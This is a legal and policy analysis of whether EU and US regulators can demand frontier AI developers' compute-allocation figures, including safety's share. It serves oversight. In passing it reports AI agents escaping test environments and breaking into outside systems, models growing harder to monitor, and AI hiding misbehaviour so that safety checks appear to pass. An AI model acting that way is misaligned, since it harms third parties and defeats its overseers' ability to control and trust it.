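# Can regulators use existing powers to find out how AI developers split their computing power?

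## What is compute allocation data, and why would a regulator want it?

Compute allocation data are records of how frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, divide their compute among serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips over time. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or arithmetic operations, and finance departments measure it in money. Developers ration compute because they have less of it than they could use.

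Developers rarely publish records of how they split their computing power, and none of the AI statutes of the European Union, California or New York expressly requires them to. Officials in all three places can question developers under other powers, some written for AI and some much older. Whether they can already use those powers to get the records depends first on what the records contain and why an official would need them.

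### Three uses of one pool

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) describes serving customers, capability research and safety research as competing for the same chips, so an hour of chip time spent on one is unavailable for the other two. Serving customers means running a finished model (inference) to answer questions, write code or do other paid work. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm.

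Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The description appears in the registration statement it filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Managers therefore largely choose the split and can revise it. Their flexibility has limits, though, and Anthropic also warned investors that leased or dedicated infrastructure might suit it poorly if its needs changed.

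Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company, is hard to classify because much of it is now research. The same kind of inference can produce software for a customer or code for the developer's next training run.

### Why the split matters when AI does the research

Counting staff is not as good a way as it once was to judge whether a developer's safety work is keeping up, because AI models now lead some of the research. Anthropic calculated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from high-level instructions while humans supervise. The figure was for August 2026. In February it was below 1%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

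METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

When AI agents do the research, developers need compute to run the agents as well as their experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. Doubling only the compute for experiments raises the pace by about 37%. Doubling both compute and labour doubles the pace, and if AI agents supply the labour, more chips can increase both. The model describes software progress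 in general, and nobody has shown that safety research follows the same curve. But if it does, even roughly, a developer that keeps adding chips to capability research and few to safety research is widening the gap between the two, however many staff it assigns to each.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect safety work to lag. Safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. An AI system that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look like a success. Faster research would then produce new capabilities before the safeguards they need.

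IT之家 reports Anthropic's reasonable caveat that safety's share of compute does not measure the total effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training. A developer could halve its safety share by starting one very large training run while every safety project carried on as before. This is a good argument against judging a developer on one percentage from one week. It is less persuasive as a reason not to collect the data, because a regulator with absolute quantities over several months could tell a shrinking safety programme from a growing training run.

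Some policy proposals would go further and try to change the split. The think tank IFP suggests setting thresholds for risky automated research and giving developers that cross one incentives to move compute and talent towards customers or safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. None of these proposals is law. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research either. An official who asked for the split in December 2026 therefore could not justify the request as a check on compliance with a quota. The request would need a broader basis, such as checking whether the developer manages the risks of its models as the law requires.

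### The records that would show it

Much of the data needed to show how a developer splits its computing power already exists. A developer's chips are grouped in clusters, and a program called a scheduler queues jobs and assigns them to chips. The scheduler's log records who submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Project tags, where staff apply them, link a job to a team or purpose. Internal budgets show what managers planned to spend on each area, which can differ from what teams used. Cloud bills give totals by account and chip type, and have the advantage of coming from an outside company.

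*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to turn such records into a disclosure. The developer would log each workload's chip-hours, owner, chip type and time window and, depending on the kind of work, the model, code or data involved. It would then convert the hours into a common unit, sort the workloads into capability work and everything else, and estimate how much compute stood idle. In the paper's hypothetical example, capability research takes 64%, customers 19%, filters against misuse 4%, other research 4% and idle chips 7%. The remaining 2% is customer traffic that the developer later uses for training.

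A total in chip-hours depends on the conversion rates the developer picks, because an hour on one type of chip is not equivalent to an hour on another. Anthropic, for example, trains and serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to the programmer Willison's transcript of a video the company made for investors.

Chan and colleagues proposed a measurement of this kind in March 2026, as the twelfth of fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. They would divide a developer's compute, counted in arithmetic operations, among these activities:

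- pre-training, mid-training and post-training, the successive stages of making a model
- evaluation and experimentation
- internal inference, such as coding and research agents
- external deployment

They rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. They argue that developers probably already track compute meticulously to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. A system for classifying the uses is missing, and they suggest software that tags jobs entering the cluster and a second program that sorts the logs of internal agents.

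These categories do not include safety research. Chan and colleagues designed the metric to detect automation, which would show up as a shift towards internal inference, and a safety team's experiments would be counted together with every other team's. A regulator who adopted their list unchanged would learn a good deal about automation but could not calculate the share of compute used for safety research.

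They consider the metric highly sensitive because the figures would reveal a developer's resources and research productivity to rivals, so they advise governments to build systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets well, but they would not show whether one developer's safety work had fallen behind. Their next metric, compute as a percentage of all research spending, is less sensitive and easier to produce, since companies already keep research accounts for tax. It would not separate compute used for safety from compute used for capability either.

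Compute allocation data is commercially sensitive. The nonprofit METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. Anthropic had invited METR to do the evaluation, and it would be unlikely to share such details more readily with a regulator it had not invited.

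### One developer, several safety shares

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute in a month, as follows.

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 450 |
| Final training runs | 200 |
| Capability experiments | 250 |
| Training for helpful and harmless behaviour | 60 |
| Safety evaluations | 15 |
| Alignment research | 15 |
| Misuse filters on customer traffic | 10 |

The safety share depends on what counts as safety work, even when the chips are used in the same way. The narrowest definition covers only alignment research, the attempt to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, which takes 15 units, or 1.5%. Adding the evaluations, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and the misuse filters brings the share to 40 units, or 4%. Adding the behaviour training as well brings it to 100 units, or 10%.

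The total used to calculate safety's share matters as much. If the developer counts only research and development, leaving out customer traffic and the filters that run on it, the total falls from 1,000 units to 540.

| What counts as safety work | Share of all compute | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research alone | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| With evaluations and filters | 4% | 5.6% (filters drop out) |
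| With behaviour training as well | 10% | 16.7% |

The same month thus yields anything from 1.5% to 16.7%, and a developer could defend each figure.

The behaviour training is the hardest item to classify. It teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model pleasant and useful enough to sell. Dean and Larsen would count any compute that improves capabilities as capability compute, even if it also improves safety, so most of those 60 units would probably not count as safety compute. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give.

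In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar position. They want a definition that companies can't escape by reframing their projects, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss work that does advance capabilities. They note that the most robust rule would be to count everything a developer does as capability work, but they reject it, partly because it would leave companies no room to spend their remaining compute on safety.

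Gan simulated a regulator that must fix the compute shares before knowing how safety research works. In his baseline case, as long as safety work did not also advance capability, not knowing how productive it was raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. Where safety work might also advance capability, the increase was as much as 5.9 points. The inputs are assumed, so the sizes mean little, but the gap suggests that an official should worry more about whether projects labeled "safety" also advance capability than about how productive they are.

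A sensible request would therefore ask for the seven lines of the table, with a description of what each line and the total include. The regulator could then calculate "the safety share" itself instead of asking the developer for it.

### What is already public

Anthropic has published more on this than most developers. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of three measures meant to give the public, outside evaluators and governments a better view. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is a fair description of total compute, but much less so of the labels for what the compute was used for.

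Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research about 12%, according to the EconoTimes article *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These percentages exclude the compute used to serve customers. If research and development took half of all Anthropic's compute that week, safety's share of the total would be 3%. The estimate also relies on what Gan calls best-effort labels.

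The securities filing covers a longer period in less detail. Gan calculates from its financial statements that compute for paying customers made up at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The remainder, at least 62% and then at least 73%, includes free users and every kind of internal use, so it doesn't measure research alone. Safety research is included but not reported separately, and the figures count dollars rather than chip-hours. Anthropic also told investors that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its lawyers might well say the same to a regulator who asked for a breakdown, although the July estimate shows that the company can produce one.

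Outsiders have to estimate how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, splits its compute. According to the figures Gan collects, about three quarters of its compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. The research group Epoch AI converted the electric power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, but this total doesn't show how the compute is divided. Epoch AI also broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending, relying on press reports, and estimated total expenses at about $9.7 billion and the cost of training models at $4.1 billion. Outsiders can use estimates of this kind to roughly separate compute for research from compute for serving customers, but not to identify how much goes to safety work.

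In July 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had in 2023, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the total if its compute had since grown tenfold. In May 2024 the two leaders of the team responsible, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised share. OpenAI had published no allocation figures, so outsiders could not check whether it had kept the pledge or whether the report was accurate.

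### A duty to report and a power to ask

A regulator can legally obtain such figures in two ways. The first is a reporting duty, which requires a developer to send or publish specified information without being asked. For example, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But a reporting duty covers only what legislators thought to list, and they did not list the compute split.

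An investigative power lets an official demand information that the recipient would not otherwise have to hand over. It is the more promising route here because it can cover records that no statute mentions. For each demand, however, the official needs a lawful purpose and a reason why the records serve it, and the developer can dispute both. Examples include Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents from model providers, and the investigative subpoenas that US attorneys general can issue before filing a lawsuit.

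The authorities below hold different mixtures of the two. New York's AI statute, the RAISE Act, had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

| Authority | Main role | Powers begin |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, European Commission | Demands information from providers and evaluates models under the AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives developers' reports under SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
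| California attorney general | Enforces SB 53; issues investigative subpoenas | 1 January 2026 for SB 53; subpoena power is older |
| New York attorney general | Enforces the RAISE Act; issues investigative subpoenas | 1 January 2027 for the RAISE Act; subpoena power is older |
| New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Administers the RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |

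## Can the AI Office demand the figures under Article 91?

Requests for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act go to providers, the Act's term for companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, handles the requests.

Article 91 does not mention compute. To get a developer's allocation figures, the AI Office would have to show that the figures are necessary for checking whether the developer complies with the Act. It could probably do that for the compute a developer uses for testing a particular model or for that model's safeguards. It is harder to justify asking for the share of its total compute that a developer devotes to safety, though the argument is much stronger if the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

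### What the article allows

The European Commission's *Article 91*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, lets the Commission ask for the documentation that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for "any additional information" necessary to check whether the provider complies with the Act.

The documentation that the Act already requires won't show how a developer splits its compute. Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, and the technical file it requires includes the compute used to train the model, but that figure covers one model and excludes the developer's other computing. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties produce records of tests, risks and incidents. Neither article requires a provider to record how it divides compute across the company,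 so a developer could hand over every document the Act requires without revealing the share it uses for safety.

The AI Office would therefore have to rely on the words "any additional information". This phrase is broad and covers answers as well as documents, so a developer could not refuse merely because it has no existing document on how it allocates compute. But the information must help assess whether that provider complies with the AI Act, so the AI Office could not demand it just to learn about the industry or design future legislation.

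The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends a request, and for compute it probably should. Officials who don't know how a developer labels its computing jobs will struggle to write a question that its engineers can answer. A few meetings could establish which records exist, how far back they go and which team keeps them. Dialogue can also replace a request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some providers received no request in August 2026 because the Commission had already been in close contact with them (Henning, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

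A request can also start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. If the panel submits a "duly substantiated" request, the Commission may demand information that is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's own tasks. One of these tasks is to alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks, so the information doesn't have to bear on whether a provider has broken a rule. That could make it easier to obtain allocation data. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission's page about it, to discuss loss of control, how easily people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. An expert judging how close a developer is to recursive self-improvement would clearly find it useful to know how much compute the developer's research agents use.

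This route has two difficulties. The Commission can refuse the panel's request, because the article uses the word "may". And the panel's formal alerts concern a particular model that poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, so the panel would have to connect the company's overall compute to some model. That connection would be easier to make for research agents, which run on an identifiable model, than for the whole safety budget.

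Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The statement of purpose matters most in a dispute, because a court would use it to judge whether the information was necessary.

The power also applies only to the model's provider or the provider's representative. The AI Office could not use Article 91 to get cloud bills from a company that only rents chips to the developer, so it would have to ask the developer for its copies. Amazon and Google both rent out chips and develop models. The Commission can question them about their own models, but that does not allow it to question them about a customer.

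### The duties that make compute relevant

Article 55 sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's examples of systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

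Compute bears most directly on the duty to evaluate, because the amount a tester uses can change the result. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a company network by letting it work as an agent, with a cap on how much text it may generate. A model that fails under a small cap may succeed under one ten times larger, or on its twentieth attempt. If a criminal had enough compute for the larger cap and the evaluation team did not, the test has understated the danger. A regulator who sees only the final score, such as "0 of 10 attempts succeeded", can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers had too little compute.

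The figures are less closely linked to mitigation. Some safeguards use compute in proportion to how widely they are applied. A filter that screens every customer conversation, for example, needs more chips than one that screens a sample. Other safeguards, such as a rule that locks an account after a suspicious request, need almost no compute. A low figure might therefore mean that a safeguard is applied sparingly or that it needs little compute to work, so officials would need a description of the method as well as the number.

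The cybersecurity and incident duties add little to the AI Office's grounds for demanding the figures. Protecting a model from theft depends mostly on access controls and staff. After an incident, though, the AI Office might want to know whether the developer had enough compute to run its monitoring system on all its agents, and that question would be narrow and well founded.

None of the four duties mentions resources, but the Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary document of 2025 that lets signatories show how they meet the Act's duties, and its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Several of its provisions concern compute directly:

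- Measure 8.2 commits signatories to have their management bodies oversee the resources that go to the people responsible for systemic risk. The resources must be appropriate to the risks and must include staff, money, access to information and "computational resources".
- Appendix 3.4 commits them to give model evaluation teams "adequate compute budgets", enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
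- Measure 7.3 commits them to describe, in the Model Report that they send to the AI Office, the access and other resources that their evaluation teams and outside evaluators received.

These provisions are much more useful to the AI Office than Article 55 alone. The office cannot judge whether a compute budget is "adequate" without knowing roughly how large it is. Under Measure 7.3, the office should also already hold some description of evaluators' resources for each signatory's model. If a developer has written only that its teams had "sufficient compute", the office can easily justify asking for the number.

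I think a developer that has signed the Code would fail if it objected that the Code is voluntary and that Article 91 concerns compliance "with this Regulation". The Code's content is only part of the reason. Article 89 of the Act expressly lets the AI Office monitor adherence to approved codes of practice, and Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. If a company offers its adherence to the Code as proof that it obeys the law, questions about that adherence are relevant to whether it complies with the Act.

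The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the best-known developer that declined (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). When the Commission published its list in August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here.

The AI Office cannot cite Measure 8.2 as a commitment against Meta or any other developer that has not signed the Code. It can still use Article 55, which requires providers who follow neither a code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The developer then has to explain its own method, and officials can ask what resources it devotes to that method. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's, and a company that did so would have to address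 compute. Christoph adds that, under the guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests and will have to give more detail. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions accountability and governance processes as ways to manage systemic risk. A recital creates no duty, but this one would help the Commission argue that how a company funds its risk management is relevant.

### How EU courts read "necessary"

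No EU court had interpreted Article 91 by early December 2026. The nearest case law comes from competition law, where the Commission has long had the power to demand "all necessary information" from companies. Courts there ask whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it sent the request, that the information would help it decide whether the suspected infringement had taken place. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the information will be useful, or that it couldn't finish the case without it.

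The companies' best precedent is *HeidelbergCement*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2016. The Commission suspected cement makers of restricting imports, sharing markets and coordinating prices. In 2011, more than two years after its first inspections, it sent them a very long questionnaire. The court annulled the decision requiring answers because the Commission's explanation of its suspicions was too brief, vague and generic for such a late and demanding request. Without a precisely stated purpose, neither the company nor a judge could tell which questions were necessary.

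A request for compute figures should therefore state a specific purpose. A purpose such as "to understand how the provider prioritises safety" would invite the same criticism. A judge could compare each question with a duty if the stated purpose were "to assess whether the evaluation of Model M for cyber risk used state-of-the-art methods".

The Commission could cite *Qualcomm* (2021) against a different objection, that answering would take too much work. In that case, it was investigating whether the chipmaker had sold chips below cost to drive out a smaller rival. After issuing formal charges, it demanded detailed data on prices and costs. Qualcomm objected to the volume of data and to having to assemble and process it for the Commission. The Court of Justice upheld the request because a heavy workload can be proportionate when the investigation requires it.

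An AI developer would face a similar task if it had to sort six months of scheduler logs by purpose. *Qualcomm* suggests that it could not refuse for that reason alone. But the burden must still be proportionate to the purpose of the request, and sorting six months of logs for every cluster is much more work than sorting those for the evaluation of one model.

The third case, *Meta Platforms Ireland*, concerned how broad a request can be. The Commission had ordered Facebook to produce internal documents containing certain search terms, including ordinary phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us". The company argued that the terms would catch large amounts of irrelevant and private material. In 2023 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed the challenge. It held that the company had not shown that the terms it specifically contested were unnecessary, and it accepted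 a secure virtual data room as protection for documents with sensitive personal data. The same arrangement would suit scheduler logs, which can contain employees' names and the titles of secret projects.

The analogy with competition law is useful but imperfect, and the differences help both the AI Office and developers. Competition cases normally start from a suspected infringement. Article 91 refers to "assessing compliance", so the AI Office can presumably ask a developer about its evaluations without first suspecting that they were poor. That resembles a competition sector inquiry, in which the Commission can question a whole industry without accusing any one company. But without a suspicion, a court has less to go on when judging whether a request is necessary. If the Commission suspects a price cartel, a judge can ask whether a document might show price-fixing. Almost any fact about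 a company could bear on a duty as open-ended as "assess and mitigate systemic risks", so a court may insist on a closer link between the information requested and the duty.

A developer would also argue for a stricter meaning of "necessary". In EU data protection law, a measure is not necessary if something less intrusive would achieve its aim reasonably well. Under this test, the AI Office would have to explain why it can't simply look at evaluation results and safeguards instead of counting chips. It has a good answer for a single model, because the results are hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into them. Its case for requesting the company-wide share is weaker. A carefully explained request for that share would probably pass the competition test but might not pass the data-protection test.

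Any request for the figures must be proportionate, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law, although Article 91 mentions it only for requests from the scientific panel. A court would consider commercial sensitivity when weighing the burden, but competition practice gives little support for treating business secrets as a reason to withhold information from the Commission altogether.

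### A specimen request

A request that took these points into account might read as follows, for an imaginary provider whose Model M has systemic risk.

> This request is based on Article 91(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in connection with Article 55(1)(a) and (b). Its purpose is to assess whether the provider evaluated Model M with state-of-the-art methods, whether it mitigates the model's systemic risks, and whether the people responsible for that work have adequate resources, including under Measure 8.2 and Appendix 3.4 of the Code of Practice. For the period from 1 March to 31 August 2026, the provider must report the compute used to evaluate Model M, by type of risk, in chip-hours for each type of chip. For each evaluation, it must state the limit on compute per attempt and the number of attempts. It must also list any request for compute from the evaluation team that managers refused,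 reduced or delayed. For the same period, it must report the compute used to develop and run each safeguard for Model M, and the share of customer and internal traffic that each one screens. It must also report its total compute, divided into customer service, final training runs, capability experiments, behaviour training, safety evaluations, alignment research and misuse filters, and describe what each category includes and how it classified work that served more than one purpose. Finally, it must provide its planned division of compute among the same categories for the next twelve months. The provider must reply within four weeks of receiving this request. Article 101 provides for fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

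The four items vary in strength. No court has tested them, so the grades here are a judgement based on the text and the competition cases.

| Item | Against a Code signatory | Against a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluating Model M | Strong | Strong |
| 2. Safeguards for Model M | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
| 3. Company-wide safety share | Arguable | Weak |
| 4. Planned allocation | Weak | Very weak |

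Evaluation compute comes first because it concerns one model and one express duty, and because the number affects how far anyone can trust the test. The question about refused requests for compute may be the most valuable part of the document. An outsider can learn little from a total such as 40,000 chip-hours, but a company would find it hard to explain a record showing that its evaluation team asked for 40,000 and got 10,000. The item also closely matches what signatories have already committed to describe under Measure 7.3.

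The duty behind the safeguards item is equally clear, but compute is weaker evidence of whether a safeguard works. A developer could reasonably offer to let officials test the filter instead. Asking what share of traffic each safeguard screens makes the request harder to avoid, because testing a filter doesn't provide information about conversations that never pass through it. Officials would also have to ask whether the developer counted behaviour training as a safeguard.

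To calculate the share of a company's compute that goes to safety, the AI Office would need both the safety figure and the total, and it has a stronger case for demanding the first. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources for the people responsible for systemic risk, and the compute that goes to safety staff fits that requirement well. The case is weaker for the total, especially the amount used for capability research. A developer would argue that whether a safety team has enough compute depends on the work the team has to do, and that the compute used for chatbots or training runs is irrelevant.

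The best answer to this is that capability research creates part of the safety team's work. The Code lists a model's capacity to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. If a developer doubles the compute for its research agents, the models that its safety staff must evaluate may arrive sooner and be more capable. The AI Office could therefore reasonably want to know how much compute goes to research agents and how much to safety work before deciding whether the safety staff have enough. This argument supports asking about capability compute and AI-driven research. It is a weaker reason to ask how much compute serves customers, except where officials need that figure to check that the categories add up to the total.

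A cautious AI Office would probably ask for absolute amounts of safety and capability compute, explain how they relate to systemic risk, and leave the full breakdown for a follow-up request. The case for asking a non-signatory is weaker because Measure 8.2 does not apply to it, which leaves only the general duty to mitigate. But a company that defended its compliance by pointing to the size of its safety programme would itself make the figures relevant.

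The AI Office's case for demanding figures is weakest for future allocation, because a company cannot have complied or failed to comply through compute it has not yet used. Measure 1.1 of the Code offers some support, since it has signatories describe planned as well as existing safety processes and estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. The AI Office could therefore ask what evaluation compute a developer has reserved for a model it expects to reach a higher level.

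The AI Office might do better to drop the forecast and ask for the budget that the company's management body last approved for its risk staff, with the papers that body considered. The budget already exists, and it would show whether management oversees the allocation, as Measure 8.2 requires. It would also contain most of the plan anyway.

### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The Office titled the documents "Simple request for information" and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

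In competition law, a "simple request" is a technical term for one that a company may decline to answer without risking a fine, though it may not give false answers. The Commission can follow up with a binding decision. Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and binding decisions, and providers "shall supply" what the Commission requests. The Commission nonetheless seems to intend a similar sequence. Henning reported that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine for not answering.

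Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. On 1 September, the Commission publicly confirmed that it had written to dozens of companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), but it did not publish their names. Questions about copyright seem to account for much of the large number. Henning reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright and that some developers of the most advanced models were asked separate questions about safety, but does not say how many.

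Virkkunen described the safety questions to Henning in some detail. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure to stop people or an AI system from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. The question about outside evaluators is the closest to compute, because a full answer might include the evaluators' computing budget. Nothing in her description suggests that the Commission asked for that budget or for the internal teams' budget.

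Her public remarks in October covered the same subjects. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that they dealt with three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that on the same day she called the EU's existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" and did not name any company.

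The news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after attacks by AI systems that had escaped control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as an investigation. An OpenAI agent had left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three other organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing at all, and the answer also matters for research compute.

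In November, the Commission asked the two companies more specific questions about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), but it is unclear whether the panel used its formal right under Article 91 or only helped with the drafting. The Commission also sought information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

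As of early December 2026, no request is known to have asked about compute, either for evaluating one model or for the company as a whole. The Commission has not published the questionnaires, so such a question may exist, but neither officials nor reporters have mentioned one. The November questions allow an obvious follow-up. If a company reports stronger monitoring or more testing since an incident, the Commission could ask in the next round how much compute it added and where it took the chips from.

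In an open letter to EU leaders in November, the Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about compute use, Uuk reports. The AI Office may be limited more by staff than by the law. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU expand its supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 people by 2030. Officials could quickly request a table of chip-hours, but if they couldn't check the conversion rates and job labels behind it, they would have to take the developer's word for the result.

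## Do the EU powers reach internal research and unreleased models?

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models on the European market, but much of a frontier developer's compute goes to experiments and to models that only its own staff can use. Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. How much the AI Office can learn about a developer's compute split therefore depends on when the Act begins to apply to a model.

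The Commission says the Act's duties begin with a model's main training run, before any release. Several lawyers believe they begin only at release. Small experiments and some safety research fall outside the Act on either view. The AI Office's best way to learn about such work is to ask how much computing power it used, as evidence about a model that the Act does cover.

### What the text covers and excludes

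A developer becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". Offering the model through a free chatbot counts, as does selling access to it.

The Act defines a separate term, "putting into service", only for AI systems, although the research exclusions below also apply it to models. A system is a model together with the software and permissions that let it do something, such as a chat window or the ability to run code. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to someone for first use, or for its "own use in the Union". Because the Act has no such rule for models alone, a developer that keeps a new model to itself has not clearly done anything that makes it the model's provider.

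Three provisions then exclude research:

- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company has "specifically developed and put into service" for scientific research and nothing else.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions does not benefit from this exclusion.
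- Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release.

The scientific exclusion lasts as long as the model serves only scientific purposes, while the testing exclusion ends when the model is released. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 but left both exclusions unchanged. Legislators adopted it on 8 July, before the summer's testing incidents became public, so the lack of change is weak evidence of what they would want for unreleased models.

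### The Commission's case for the whole lifecycle

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support its position. They consider a model's lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run", the main run in which the model acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data. The lifecycle includes everything the same company later does to develop the model, before or after release. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate the risks throughout this lifecycle.

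The Commission repeated this position after the incidents, telling Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the large pre-training run until the company retires it.

Recital 114 supports the Commission's position because it says providers should take measures along the entire lifecycle. Article 52 supports it better, because it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company can know this before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the run begins, to two significant figures and with an explanation of the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company should still monitor its actual and expected compute in case the total rises.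 These steps would make little sense if the Act applied only after release.

The AI Office also learns from the notification, without making a request, how much compute a developer plans to use to train a particular unreleased model. The notification doesn't show how much compute the developer uses for other work.

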